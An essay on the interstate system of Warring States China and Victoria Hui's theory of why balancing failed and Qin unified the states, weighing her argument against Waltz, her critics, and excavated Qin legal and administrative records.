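# Warring States China and Interstate Competition That Ends in Universal Empire

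## Ancient China's rival states and the theory their history challenges

Between 656 and 221 BC the northern and central parts of what is now China formed a system of independent states. They fought one another, made and broke alliances, and copied one another's methods of government, until one of them, Qin, conquered the rest and its king proclaimed himself First Emperor in 221 BC. Historians divide these centuries into the Spring and Autumn period and the Warring States period, and usually treat both as the run-up to the Chinese empire, a form of rule that lasted, through many changes, until the early twentieth century.

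The same centuries pose a problem for the leading theories of international politics, which hold that when many states compete, the threatened ones will arm themselves or combine against whichever grows too strong, so that no state ends up ruling the others. Early modern Europe, the source of most of the theorists' examples, fits that expectation, but in China only one state remained after 435 years of competition. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), the political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui asks why two systems that went through such similar competition reached "diametrically opposite outcomes". She thinks few people had asked because, as she puts it in *A Dynamic Theory of World Politics* (2005), political scientists and historians of Europe take checks and balances for granted there, while the Chinese and sinologists take a universal empire for granted in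 China.

### From Zhou vassals to seven kingdoms

The states began as vassals of the Zhou kings, who from about 1045 BC ruled from the Wei River valley in the west and controlled many lords on the Yellow River plain to the east. In 771 BC a non-Chinese people overran the western base, and the court fled to an enclave surrounded by its vassals' lands. In Kalavinka Advisors' interview *Confucius, the Warring States Period, and Why Understanding Classical China is Key*, the historian Andrew Seth Meyer describes how the move deprived the kings of troops and income, and how their authority shrank from then until the dynasty ended in 256 BC. The vassals became sovereign in practice, and in the fourth century BC the strongest of them began calling themselves kings. *Zhongguo*, the modern Chinese word for China, often translated as "Middle Kingdom", originally meant "central states".

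In *Biases and Their Sources* (2005), the historian Yuri Pines argues from inscriptions that the Zhou kings remained the ritual heads of the Chinese world long after they had lost their military power. One late Qin king had a prayer carved on jade tablets in which he laments that the house of Zhou has vanished and that he no longer knows the proper way to sacrifice. No ruler of the Warring States dared to take the Zhou kings' highest title, Son of Heaven. So the lords still wanted the king's blessing, but he had no army to stop them from conquering each other.

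By the fourth century BC seven large states had absorbed most of the small ones. Qin lay in the west, in the old Zhou heartland, Chu in the south, Qi in the east and Yan in the far north. The other three, Zhao, Wei and Han, filled the centre, with Zhao to the north, Han to the south and Wei between them. All three were fragments of a single earlier power, Jin. (The state of Han has nothing to do with the later Han dynasty, which ruled the empire after Qin's fall.)

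| Date (BC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 771 | The Zhou kings lose their western base and move east |
| 656 | Qi leads a northern alliance against Chu |
| 546 | Jin and Chu make peace after a century of rivalry |
| 453 | Jin breaks up into Han, Wei and Zhao |
| 356 | Qin begins the reforms that make it a great power |
| 334–325 | The rulers of Wei and Qi, then of Qin, take the title of king |
| 284 | An alliance crushes Qi |
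| 256 | The Zhou dynasty ends |
| 230–221 | Qin conquers Han, Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and Qi |

Scholars disagree about when the Spring and Autumn period gave way to the Warring States. Meyer begins the Warring States in 481 BC and Pines in 453 BC, with the break-up of Jin. The choice makes little difference. The starting date of the whole system matters more, because most historians begin in 770 BC, with the Spring and Autumn period, while Hui begins in 656 BC.

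Hui bases her dating of the system on a definition by the political scientist Jack Levy, who counts a group of states as an international system only if each has centralised power over a territory, none answers to a higher secular authority, and their security depends on one another's actions. The flight of the Zhou court left the states without a higher authority, but they took longer to become mutually dependent. Following the historian Bruce Brooks, Hui writes that people and messages travelled so slowly that the states did not become aware of one another until around 659 BC. Chu then attacked the small state of Zheng repeatedly between 659 and 653 BC, and in 656 Qi mobilised a northern alliance to help Zheng. This was the first war to involve most of the major powers, and in preparing for it Qi pioneered sending envoys and marking borders. Levy similarly dates the European system to the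 French invasion of Italy in 1494 and the treaty that other powers concluded against France the next year.

The choice seems defensible, and it does not affect the outcome that needs explaining. But it leaves out more than a century of local wars, which matters for any percentage calculated over the whole period. It also means Hui's system begins with a successful act of resistance to a would-be conqueror.

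### Three centuries of failed bids

Hui calls a state that tries to subjugate the others in its system a domination-seeker. Chu was the first. The alliance of 656 checked its push into the central plain, but Qi, which had led the alliance and had ambitions of its own, soon declined because of power struggles at home. Jin then took over the resistance to Chu and defeated its next advance in 632. For most of the following century, a camp around Jin and a camp around Chu competed without either subduing the other. Both courted Qin, which was weaker than either, and Hui suggests that Qin may even have acted as the balancer, an outside state whose support keeps two rivals evenly matched. The two camps made peace in 546.

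The next threat came from Wu, a south-eastern state with its capital at modern Suzhou. Wu had only recently adopted the political customs of the Zhou world, and its people did not speak Chinese. In 506 BC its army captured the capital of Chu, but Chu drove the invaders out with Qin's help. Wu's king then turned north to win prestige against the states of the plain. His minister Wu Zixu kept warning him about Yue, a vassal on Wu's southern flank, and the king had him executed. Yue destroyed Wu in 473 BC and afterwards mostly left the great powers alone and attacked weak neighbours.

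Three of the clans that ruled Jin, the most successful of the early powers, divided the state in 453 BC. *The warring states period* (2020), a chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Early China*, dates the hegemony of Wei, one of the resulting states, to the late fifth century and the first half of the fourth. Between 419 and 385 BC Wei took large tracts on the west bank of the Yellow River from Qin.

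In 360 BC, one state was ahead of the others, but none could conquer the rest, and three centuries of attempts had failed. Another attempt soon failed too. Wei invaded Zhao in 354 and Han in 344, and both times Qi intervened and defeated it. Qi made a second bid of its own, which ended in 284 when an alliance broke its power.

An observer in the fifth century BCE would almost certainly not have picked Qin as the eventual winner. The *Mozi*, a collection of teachings from the period, discusses the military powers of that century without mentioning Qin. The *Zuozhuan*, the main chronicle of the Spring and Autumn period, predicts that Qin will never again march eastwards. Pines thinks its author may have drawn that conclusion, which was reasonable at the time, from Qin's internal turmoil and shrinking borders in the fifth century.

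These failures only partly fit the idea that rivals pull down whoever rises. Of the six bids, counting Qi's two separately, other states stopped three by force (Chu's, Wei's and Qi's second). Jin fought Chu to a draw and then fell to its own noble clans. Qi's first period of leadership ended in a domestic quarrel, and Wu overreached and lost to a neighbour it had ignored. Hui groups all six under two restraints that theorists of international politics recognise. One is resistance by rivals, and the other is the rising costs of expansion, in which each further conquest takes more resources and yields less until expansion stops. This grouping is reasonable but incomplete, because at least two of the six failures owed a good deal to internal collapse, which neither restraint explains.

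### What Waltz expected

The best-known account of why such bids should fail comes from *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. It starts from anarchy, which in this literature means that no authority above the states can make them keep their promises or protect them from attack. Each state therefore has to look after itself.

Waltz needs only one further assumption, that states want to survive. A state that grows much stronger than its neighbours could threaten their survival, and since they cannot appeal to anyone, they have to resist it themselves. They can do this externally, by allying against it, or internally, by building up their own armies and economies. Political scientists call both balancing. The opposite, joining the stronger side, is bandwagoning, and Waltz expected states to avoid it and "flock" to the weaker side instead.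 The result is a balance of power, a distribution of strength in which no state can conquer the rest. Even if each state wants to dominate the others, their efforts to avoid being dominated will produce this balance. Waltz was confident that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another."

His second claim is that states competing under anarchy tend to imitate whatever has worked for others, because those that fail to keep up put themselves in danger. If one state builds a better army, the rest copy it, and the first state's lead shrinks. Copying therefore makes states more alike and helps restore the balance.

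In 1986 Waltz cited China's Warring States as support for his theory, writing that where political units of any sort compete freely, their "substantive and stylistic characteristics are similar". As Hui notes, he was right about the similarity. The Chinese states went through nearly everything that European states would go through two thousand years later, including the decay of feudal ties and the rise of territorial sovereignty and central bureaucracy. They also balanced against one another and copied one another. Strictly read, Waltz's remark is only about the character of competition, but his theory as a whole also has implications for how competition ends, and the Chinese case contradicts them. Hui argues that states seeking domination have strategies too, and that these can defeat balancing.

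A defender of Waltz could treat China as an exception, since he described a tendency, and a tendency can survive one counterexample, particularly one that followed three centuries consistent with his theory. The problem with this defence is that some outcomes are harder to reverse than others, and it helps to distinguish three of them here.

Hegemony is one state's clear predominance over others that remain formally independent. Wei had it around 400 BC and Qi had it after 341 BC, but both lost it. Universal empire is one state's direct rule over all the formerly independent states of a system. Qin achieved this in 221 BC, leaving no other states to form an alliance against it. The third condition, a selection equilibrium, exists when both of Waltz's claims hold: the system always has several rivals, and competition keeps eliminating those that fail to adopt the most effective practices.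 The competition continues indefinitely, though the states involved change.

A system can resemble a selection equilibrium for a very long time without being one. If, for illustration, each bid for domination had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, four in a row would all fail about 66 percent of the time, so China's record up to 360 BC, when four bids had failed, would be unremarkable. After twenty bids, however, the chance that the system still existed would be only about 12 percent. Even balancing that defeats nine bids in ten eventually leads to empire, because only one bid has to succeed. A selection equilibrium can last only if something keeps the odds of success close to zero or lets the separate states re-emerge after a conquest. Three hundred years of failed bids are not enough to show whether either condition held in China.

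### The state of the evidence

The written record is rich but badly damaged. Qin purged the records of the states it conquered, and Meyer, who wrote *To Rule All Under Heaven* (2026), told the podcast Sinica that this made it very hard to reconstruct a verifiable chronology. The only surviving narrative history of the roughly 250 years before the Han dynasty's founding in 206 BC is the *Shiji*, or *Records of the Historian*, which Sima Qian wrote about a century after the founding. He had access to Qin's own annals, which are now lost, but for the other states he relied heavily on collections of anecdotes. These are full of speeches in which travelling advisers try to persuade a king. The speeches were written to promote a policy or to show how to promote one, so they may not reflect what statesmen believed.

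Pines tested Sima Qian's picture of Qin against the tombs, inscriptions and bamboo legal texts that archaeologists have found since the 1970s. Sima Qian seems more reliable on what happened than on what the people of Qin were like. He portrayed early Qin as remote and half barbarian, but its nobles' graves contain the sets of bronze vessels that Zhou custom fixed for each rank, just as graves further east do. Inscriptions also mention visits to Qin by Zhou kings that no chronicle reports. However, a clay document confirms a royal gift to Qin's ruler that the *Shiji* dates to 334 BC, and Pines considers it beyond doubt that Qin was transformed after its reforms.

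Numbers are harder to test in this way, and even their units can be unclear. The sources report that Qin offered Chu 600 *li* of land (a *li* is roughly half a kilometre), but historians disagree about whether this means 600 square *li* or a square with sides of 600 *li*, which would be 600 times as large.

Counts of wars may also be skewed by uneven sources. The *Zuozhuan* and other early texts come from the eastern states and mention Qin only in passing, when it dealt with Jin or Chu. For the later period, Sima Qian had Qin's annals but lacked most of its rivals'. The counts could therefore miss some of Qin's early wars and some later wars among its rivals. Both gaps would make Qin's turn to aggression in the fourth century look sharper than it was.

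## Hui's theory of how balancing fails

Hui set out her theory in the 2004 article and expanded it the next year in a book, *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe*, which also covers relations between rulers and their subjects. She argues that theorists of international politics have studied what stops a would-be conqueror much more closely than what helps one. Threatened states can ally and arm, but the would-be conqueror can break up their alliances, deceive them and build a stronger state at home. She calls whatever protects the threatened states the "logic of balancing" and whatever helps the conqueror the "logic of domination", and she thinks either can prevail. If she is right, a lasting balance of power needs explaining as much as an empire does.

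### What holds a conqueror back

Balancing is the check Waltz relied on. Jack Levy adds that it can work without a war, because a state that expects an alliance to form against it may never attack.

Hui's account of the rising costs of expansion draws on the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who argued that a state ruins itself if it keeps expanding after conquest has stopped being profitable. Costs rise mainly because of distance. The further a state acts from its home base, the less of its power it can use, an effect the economist Kenneth Boulding called the loss-of-strength gradient. An army two months' march from home has to carry or seize its food and leave men behind to guard the road. After a victory, the conqueror also has to garrison and govern people who do not want its rule.

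These two restraints can fail separately. An alliance depends on decisions in other capitals, but distance and hostile subjects burden a conqueror even if no other state acts. A state could use bribes to break up every alliance against it and still be unable to expand more than a few hundred miles from home.

Most theorists treat both restraints as negative feedback, in which a change sets off pressures that reverse it. Following the political scientist Robert Jervis, Hui argues that international politics also contains positive feedback, in which a change sets off pressures that push it further. Conquered land can supply soldiers for the next conquest, and a state that has just lost a province is easier to attack again. Where positive feedback is stronger, a small early lead can grow until nobody can reverse it.

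### Why threatened states fail to combine

If five states stop a sixth from conquering everyone, all five are safer, including any that stayed at home. But only those that fought lose soldiers and spend money. Each therefore has a reason to leave the fighting to the others, even though all of them lose if they all do so. Social scientists call this a collective-action problem. Waltz's assumption that states want to survive does not solve it, because a state that wants to survive has a reason to hope somebody will resist, but not always a reason to go first.

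Hui connects the problem to the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Allies face a similar problem when either could make a separate peace while the other's army is in the field.

A threatened state has several alternatives to balancing. It can keep its distance from the states under attack or declare itself neutral. It can pass the buck, which means counting on others to do the balancing. It can bandwagon, which means siding with the stronger state, or appease that state by giving it something, usually territory, in the hope of satisfying it. Or it can submit. Some of these choices are reasonable for the state that makes them. A small kingdom on the conqueror's border may well last longer as its junior partner than as a member of an opposing alliance, because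 the fighting would start on the kingdom's own land.

All these choices help the conqueror, though, and bandwagoning probably helps it most. Every state that changes sides adds to the conqueror's strength and makes resistance look less promising to the next one. This is why the political scientist Randall Schweller, whom Hui follows here, associates balancing with negative feedback and bandwagoning with positive feedback.

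Staying out of an alliance stops being free-riding once the conqueror is stronger than all the remaining states combined, because joining them only invites punishment. At that point, even a state that fully understands its danger can see balancing as "futile and counterproductive", a phrase Hui borrows from the historian Paul Schroeder. States therefore may not unite when the threat becomes obvious, because the conqueror's growth both alarms them and lowers their chance of winning.

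### What the conqueror can do about it

Waltz defined external balancing to include moves that "weaken and shrink" an opposing alliance. Hui points out that the strongest state can make the same moves against the alliances that form to stop it. This strategy of divide and conquer spares that state from fighting either a united coalition or several unallied enemies at once.

Hui argues that ruthless stratagems, by which she means lying, bribery and mass killing, make it easier to divide opponents. She finds the case for them in Machiavelli and the *Sunzi*, the Chinese military classic known in English as *The Art of War*. Deception works best on targets that pursue their own gain, because a promise of land or money can tempt them away from their allies. It also costs less than a battle. Brutality prevents retaliation. Machiavelli warned that people avenge minor injuries but cannot avenge crippling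 ones, and a state that has lost most of its soldiers cannot quickly rebuild its army.

A reputation for lying should make deception less effective over time. Deception keeps working only if the targets still value the immediate gain more than they distrust the offer. That is plausible for a state under pressure, but it is an assumption about the targets, and the conqueror cannot guarantee it, however cunning.

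Hui gives most weight to what she calls self-strengthening reforms. In *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese State-making*, a later chapter, she explains that she adapted the term from the "self-strengthening movement" of China's last dynasty, the Qing, and from a classical slogan, "rich country and strong army". Waltz called such measures "internal balancing", which implies that states build up their strength only to defend themselves, but a state can just as well use a bigger army to attack its neighbours.

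Her other reason for dropping Waltz's term is that competition forces states to find more soldiers, money and talent but does not dictate how. A ruler can build up the state's administration until it can raise them directly, or he can get them from middlemen who already have them. She calls methods of the second kind self-weakening expedients. Her 2004 article contrasts the two approaches roughly as follows.

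| What the ruler needs | Self-strengthening reforms | Self-weakening expedients |
|---|---|---|
| An army | A standing army of conscripts from the state's own population | A standing army of mercenaries, raised by military contractors |
| Revenue | Direct and indirect taxes, and measures to raise production | Tax farming for ordinary income, and loans for emergencies |
| Talent | Officials chosen on merit in place of aristocrats | Offices sold to people with capital |

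(A tax farmer pays the ruler for the right to collect a tax and keeps what he collects.)

Rulers choose the expedients because they work at first. The economic historians Douglass North and Robert Thomas observed that efficient institutions repay their cost in the long run but are more expensive to set up, and a ruler at war needs troops immediately. The expedients cause trouble later because mercenaries are expensive and hard to discipline, and their contractors keep some of the command for themselves. Lenders who doubt that the ruler will repay them demand control of future taxes, and men who buy offices recover the price from the public. The ruler then starts the next war with less income of his own and has to borrow more and sell more offices.

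Hui counts some borrowing as self-strengthening reform rather than as an expedient. Britain's system of public credit qualifies because it improved the state's ability to draw directly on its population's wealth. This fits her definition, which depends on whether the state's own capacity grows. But classifying a particular loan takes judgement, and the result of the war could easily influence that judgement.

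### Why reforms matter most

Reforms weaken both restraints on a conqueror. They give it more soldiers and money than its rivals, so an alliance against it has to be larger. Better administration also lets it supply armies further from home, which flattens the loss-of-strength gradient. After a victory, its officials can tax and conscript the new subjects, so one conquest helps pay for the next instead of draining the treasury.

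Hui adds that reforms improve the other two strategies. Officials who owe their posts to ability should devise better schemes than officials who owe them to birth. A state that can fight with its own resources also needs fewer allies, so it does not have to share the spoils and loses less if a partner deserts. *Balancing in Ancient China* agrees with Hui that states balanced in both China and Europe, but presents Qin's strategies of unification as the key difference.

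Waltz expected states to copy each other's useful reforms. Hui replies with the philosopher Jon Elster's observation that people in trouble have the strongest motive to innovate but the least capacity to do it. Copying can restore a balance if the rivals start while they are still strong, but a state that waits until it has lost its best army and half its taxpayers may be unable to reform even if it knows how.

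### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose one state has a share *p* of the system's population and turns a fraction *m* of its people into soldiers. Its rivals have the remaining share, 1 − *p*, and turn a fraction *n* of their people into soldiers. A fraction *c* of the rivals' total strength joins the coalition. If numbers alone decide the war, the coalition can hold the state back when

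*c*(1 − *p*)*n* > *pm*

Let *p* be 0.15, *m* 0.12 and *n* 0.05. None of these is an estimate for Qin or any other real state. The state's soldiers then amount to 1.8 percent of the system's population, and those of all its rivals together to 4.25 percent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.42, which *c* must exceed for the rivals' coalition to outnumber the state's army.

Suppose a conqueror faces six rivals of equal size, and it takes at least three of them to stop him. If only three form an alliance, he has to detach just one of them, so even a large bribe to one court may be worth the money.

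The next table shows how large a coalition is needed as the state grows. The last column is for an unreformed state that, like its rivals, mobilises 5 percent of its people.

| The state's share of population | Share of rivals' strength needed if it mobilises 12% | Share needed if it mobilises 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 11% |
| 15% | 42% | 18% |
| 20% | 60% | 25% |
| 25% | 80% | 33% |
| 30% | More than all of it | 43% |

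Even a complete coalition fails once *p* exceeds *n*/(*m* + *n*), which is about 0.29 here. Without the reforms, the state would need half of the population to reach that point.

The table also shows positive feedback, but only if the state can draft conquered people as heavily as its own. If it grows from 15 to 25 percent of the population but gets no soldiers from its new subjects, the rivals need 48 percent of their strength to stop it, not 80. Most of the feedback in this example therefore comes from the state's ability to absorb conquests.

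The sketch leaves out distance, terrain, skill and the advantages of defence. An army far from home arrives weaker, and defenders behind walls or a river can hold out with fewer men, so a real conqueror would probably need more than 29 percent. But allies without a common commander tend to fight below their combined numbers, and a good general on either side could change the result. The calculation is useful for seeing which side a change helps, but not for predicting when a real balance will break.

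### What would count against the theory

Hui acknowledges that her theory predicts little. She thinks one can make an educated guess that the stronger side will win, but that outcomes depend on how the two sides' strategies interact and may be impossible to know in advance. Where reformed states expand whenever they can, divide their opponents and use ruthless tactics, she considers domination "not at all impossible". Where states seeking domination rely on expedients and hold back from such tactics, she expects conquest to be difficult and the system to be more likely to survive. But "not at all impossible" rules out almost nothing, so the theory fits whether a reformed and ruthless state conquers everyone or fails.

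Castro, in *The Chinese Case Against Balance of Power*, a review of Hui's book, calls the reasoning circular because it explains a state's domination by its self-strengthening, then treats the domination as evidence that it strengthened itself. He cites the book's third chapter, *Rethinking the Dynamics of International Politics in Early Modern Europe*, where Hui writes that European domination-seekers failed because they "did not follow the logic of domination fully". That formula could explain any failure, since a loser will always have left something undone. Castro also points out that conquest strengthens a state. Revolutionary France reformed and expanded at so nearly the same time that he finds it hard to tell which caused which.

 

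Castro argues that power is relative, so if every state in a system reforms, none of them gains. The sketch above supports this, because when *m* equals *n* the two cancel, and the necessary coalition is the same whether every state mobilises 5 percent or 12 percent. Castro also suggests that badly run states might be more open to empire, because weak neighbours are easy to conquer.

Hui can partly answer this objection because she does not assume that all reforms are equally good, so one state can still get ahead. Some effects of reform also do not cancel out when every state reforms. A well-run state can supply distant armies, and when it conquers another well-run state it can take over working tax offices and a chain of command, a point Hui finds in Machiavelli and Max Weber. Wars among efficient states could therefore be more decisive even if the states were evenly matched. This would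 explain why a victory is worth more in such a system, but it would not explain which state wins.

Size is a harder problem for Hui's theory. Castro remarks that the Swiss cantons could never have dominated Europe, however thoroughly they reformed. In the sketch, a state with 1 percent of the population would have to turn about half of its people into soldiers just to match a tenth of its rivals' strength. Sinno, who mostly admired the book in his 2007 review, has a similar worry. He thinks the theory is less able to predict because it leaves out geography, military innovation, revolution and the intelligence of individual leaders, which explain much of what happens in Hui's narrative. In his view, she partly makes up for this with careful process tracing, following a case step by step to see whether each supposed cause appears where it should. He also thinks she relies too uncritically on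 Machiavelli and the *Sunzi* for what rulers were thinking.

Hui answers the demand for prediction by saying that mechanisms are not universal laws. In Elster's sense, a mechanism is a causal chain recognisable in very different settings, but knowing it does not tell you when it will operate. A doctor can understand how an infection kills without being able to say which patients will die. In her later chapter, Hui defends the sociologist Charles Tilly in the same way. Tilly wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", and critics objected that wars in Latin America had left weak, indebted states. Hui answers that the critics have found scope conditions, the circumstances a mechanism needs to work. War builds states where rulers have no easy outside money, such as foreign loans or oil revenue, and where land is scarce enough to be worth fighting over.

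This is a respectable kind of explanation, but the theory can be tested only if its scope conditions are stated beforehand, rather than added after each failure to protect it. In this respect the later chapter is bolder than the 2004 article. Hui describes ancient China as a case free of all these complications, in which the cycle of war and state-building reached its "logical culmination" in empire. If she means that literally, a system that met the same conditions and stayed divided indefinitely would be evidence against her theory.

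Castro proposes testing the theory on Macedonia under Philip II, as a possible case of domination without reform, and on the United States in the Western Hemisphere, as a case of reform without territorial domination. Neither case would be a real test unless someone first defines what counts as a reform and as an attempt at domination. Philip rebuilt his army, so a defender of the theory could call him a reformer. The United States did not try to annex the whole hemisphere, so a defender could say that it lacked the ambition the theory assumes.

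Testing the links in the argument one at a time seems more promising. If reforms cause conquest, they should come before the victories. Reformed conquerors should hold and tax new land more successfully than unreformed conquerors of similar size, and alliances should break up more often when the conqueror bribes or deceives their members. If a state conquered its whole system with an administration no better than its rivals', that would count against the claim that reforms matter most, though not against the claim that domination is possible. For Qin, the test requires evidence, independent of its later victories, of what changed in its government and when.

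## Qin's reforms in texts, excavated records and statistical studies

Ancient authors credit Shang Yang with most of the change in Qin's government. He came from the ruling family of Wey, a tiny state distinct from its powerful neighbour Wei. Pines (2024), in *Shang Yang and The Book of Lord Shang*, recounts that he first looked for a post in Wei without success, then went west to Qin, where Lord Xiao (ruled 361–338 BC) was inviting foreigners to propose ways of strengthening the state. Shang Yang won the lord's confidence, became his chief minister and launched two series of reforms, which historians usually date to 356 and 350 BC. Soon after Lord Xiao died, the new ruler's court accused Shang Yang of plotting rebellion and executed him, but kept his reforms.

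### How the reforms worked

The reforms aimed for "a rich country and a strong army", a slogan whose earliest known use is in the *Book of Lord Shang*, a collection of writings by Shang Yang and his followers. They wanted people to farm and fight, but admitted that people dislike both, because farming is "bitter" and war is "dangerous". They also thought that everybody wants wealth and a good name, so people would farm if that were the only way to get rich, and fight if fighting well were the only way to gain status.

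To run such a system, officials registered each household and sorted the households into groups of five and ten, whose members shared the punishment if they failed to report a fellow member's crime. They also merged villages and small towns into counties. The ruler could dismiss a county magistrate at will, and the county's taxes and troops belonged to the ruler, whereas a nobleman with a fief traditionally kept the income from his land, commanded his own soldiers and passed both on to his heirs. Hui describes a chain of prefectures, counties, townships and villages through which the Qin court could reach individual households.

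The state granted land to the registered men. In return they owed taxes, labour on public works and military service.

Pines considers the ranks of merit the boldest of the reforms. They replaced the old aristocratic ranks, and most men could hold one whatever their birth. The number of ranks eventually grew to twenty. A soldier earned the lower ranks mainly by cutting off the heads of enemy soldiers. A rank entitled him to more land and to slaves to help him farm it, and it let him buy his way out of certain punishments. It could also lead to a job in the army or the civil administration.

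Wealthy men could buy low ranks with grain. This practice partly resembles the sale of offices, which Hui counts among self-weakening expedients, but a rank was a set of privileges and did not in itself put its holder in charge of a tax or a court.

### One household's land, taxes and service

The example of an imaginary farmer, his wife and their two sons shows how the rules combined. The rules come from texts written over more than a century, so perhaps no real family lived under all of them at once.

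Officials register the family and assign it 100 *mu* of land (about 4.6 hectares in Qin's enlarged measure). The farmer pays a tax in grain and also owes hay and straw. Under a third-century statute, officials calculate the hay and straw he owes from the size of his grant, whether or not he has cultivated all of it.

According to Sima Qian, a household with two or more grown men who had not set up separately paid a double levy. This gave a younger son a reason to move out when he grew up, and the state then gained a second farm and a second household to tax.

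The army drafts the elder son. His neighbours want him to go, since they could share his punishment if he ran away and they failed to report it. In battle he kills an armoured enemy and brings back the head. Under the rules in the *Book of Lord Shang*, this earns him one rank, a plot for a house and another 100 *mu* of fields, which doubles the family's land. Meanwhile his family farms without him, and part of its harvest feeds the army.

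When a ranked soldier died, he could leave his rank to one heir. But Pines, citing excavated laws, explains that the heir normally received a rank one or two steps lower, and for most high ranks the drop was larger. A successful soldier's grandson might therefore start near the bottom and have to fight for his own position. This preserved the incentive across generations and made it harder for a new hereditary nobility to form.

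It is unclear how much of the family's output the state took. Hui cites one historian's estimate of nearly two-thirds, but she adds that nobody had systematically analysed the total burden, which included a land tax, a head tax, labour and military service.

A budget from Wei gives some reason to doubt the estimate. The *Hanshu*, a history from the first century AD, attributes it to Li Kui, who reformed Wei before Shang Yang's time. In the budget, a family of five with 100 *mu* of land harvests 150 *shi* of grain (a *shi* was roughly 20 litres), pays 15 in tax and eats 90. If the tax had been two-thirds of the harvest, the family would have kept 50 *shi*, enough to feed fewer than three people. It would have needed a harvest of 270 *shi* to pay that tax and still have 90 to eat.

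Qin's larger *mu* may have made up some of that difference. Still, the estimate of "nearly two-thirds" makes more sense if it includes the value of labour and military service, which depends on what a month of a peasant's time was worth. Nobody knows that value, so it is probably safest to treat the estimate as a guess that the burden was very heavy.

### What the excavated documents confirm

Both of the main texts passed down by later scribes have problems as evidence. Sima Qian wrote his biography of Shang Yang about 250 years after the reforms. Pines warns that it contains legends and literary embellishments, although recently discovered inscriptions and documents support some of its details.

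The *Book of Lord Shang* is closer to the events, but several people wrote it over a long period, and five of its original 29 chapters are lost. A chapter on attracting immigrants contains information from almost eighty years after Shang Yang's death, and the final chapter seems to date from the eve of unification. But the chapter that explains why people will farm and fight was probably complete by about 330 BC. Another early chapter, on clearing wasteland, warns against hereditary nobles and never mentions the ranks of merit, so its author probably wrote it before they existed. Pines concludes that most of the datable chapters come from Shang Yang's lifetime or the generation or so after it. These chapters are good evidence of what the reformers wanted but weaker evidence of what officials did.

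One of the earliest inscribed objects from Qin's reforms is a bronze measuring vessel from 344 BC, which holds about a fifth of a litre. Its inscription names Shang Yang as the minister who fixed its volume. In 221 BC the First Emperor's officials engraved his edict on weights and measures on the same vessel, so they were still using Shang Yang's standard more than 120 years later. Such standards were important for taxation because officials could not compare grain receipts from different counties unless every county measured grain the same way.

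A land statute from 309 BC, which archaeologists found in a tomb at Qingchuan in Sichuan, uses a *mu* 240 paces long instead of 100. So the larger *mu*, which tradition attributes to Shang Yang, was in force within thirty years of his death.

The best-known legal texts come from Shuihudi, in Hubei province, where archaeologists opened the tomb of a local official named Xi in 1975. Xi died in about 217 BC and was buried with more than a thousand bamboo slips containing laws, model case reports and brief notes on his own life. One legal question concerns a robber who breaks into a man's house and wounds him. The man shouts for help, but his four neighbours are away and do not hear. Under the ruling, the neighbours escape punishment if they really were absent, but the village chief and elders are liable even if they were away.

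The Shuihudi texts also show how much the ranks were worth. In one model report, a soldier has slashed a comrade with a sword to steal a head the comrade had taken. One rule allowed a man to give back two of his ranks to free his father or mother from state bondage. Xi's notes record that officials enrolled him for service in 246 BC, when he was about sixteen. A statute on enrolment set a fine of two suits of armour for cheating over the old-age exemption.

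At Liye, in Hunan province, archaeologists found the archive of Qianling, a remote county that Qin had organised on former Chu land in 222 BC. Household registers from the site list the head of the family with his rank, then his wife, sons, daughters and any slaves, and some note that he led a group of five. A letter from 221 BC concerns seventeen households that had moved to another township without their age records. Officials in the township they had left replied that they had no such records and did not know the people's ages. Qin's officials were therefore registering their new subjects within about a year of taking over, though their records were incomplete.

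These documents confirm that the system existed, but most date from a century or more after the reforms and cannot show that Shang Yang created all of it. Qin was already founding counties before his reforms. In *State Formation and Bureaucratization* (*Journal of Economic History*, 2024), the economist Joy Chen counts eight that it founded between 480 and 395 BC. The registration of men's ages came later. Sima Qian dates the first order for it to 231 BC, and Xi's notes confirm this, since he records declaring his age that year.

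| Measure | Excavated evidence | Signs of an earlier or later date |
|---|---|---|
| Household registers | Registers and letters from Liye | Sima Qian reports registers by groups of five in 375 BC; compulsory ages date from 231 BC |
| Shared liability | Legal rulings from Shuihudi | Groups of five are older than Shang Yang, but Sima Qian credits him with the shared punishments |
| Counties | The archive of a whole county at Liye | Qin had at least eight by 395 BC |
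| Land grants tied to tax | The Qingchuan statute of 309 BC; the hay and straw tax at Shuihudi | Sima Qian dates a land tax in grain to 408 BC |
| Conscription | The enrolment statute and Xi's notes at Shuihudi | The documents are from the third century BC |
| Ranks earned in battle | Rank rules and the dispute over a head at Shuihudi | The full ladder of twenty ranks developed over time |

Pines likewise thinks it highly likely that some reforms began before Shang Yang arrived and that many matured only after his death. He sees the clearest sign of change in the burial customs of Qin's elite, which altered after the reforms. This evidence does not depend on Sima Qian or on Shang Yang's admirers. Together with the measuring vessel and the land statute, it shows that Qin's government did change before most of its conquests, as Hui's theory requires.

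### What Qin took from Wei and Chu

Few of the ideas in Qin's reforms were new. Hui writes that Qin modelled them on the programmes of earlier domination-seekers, especially Wei. Under Li Kui, Wei had revised its laws and tried to get more grain out of its land. The general Wu Qi, who had fought for Wei against Qin, later moved to Chu and persuaded its king to cut back the nobles' hereditary privileges. When that king died in 381 BC, the nobles killed Wu Qi at the funeral, and much of his programme lapsed.

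Shang Yang's career ended in much the same way, but his reforms survived him. One possible reason is that by 338 BC many people in Qin owed their land and position to the new system, though nobody can test this directly.

Hui thinks Qin's advantage was thoroughness. She quotes the historian Mark Lewis, who wrote that Qin's theorists took older models and "put them into practice more systematically" than their predecessors had. The philosopher Xunzi, who visited Qin in the third century BC, compared its soldiers with Wei's. Wei tested its elite soldiers by making them march 100 *li* in half a day with armour, a crossbow and three days' food. Those who passed received good land, and tax and labour exemptions for their households. Wei could not easily withdraw these privileges when the soldiers grew old, so its revenue shrank as it recruited more of them. Qin tied its rewards to results in battle,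 and Xunzi considered its soldiers better than Wei's. However, Qin had already been winning for generations when he wrote, so he may have been explaining its success in hindsight.

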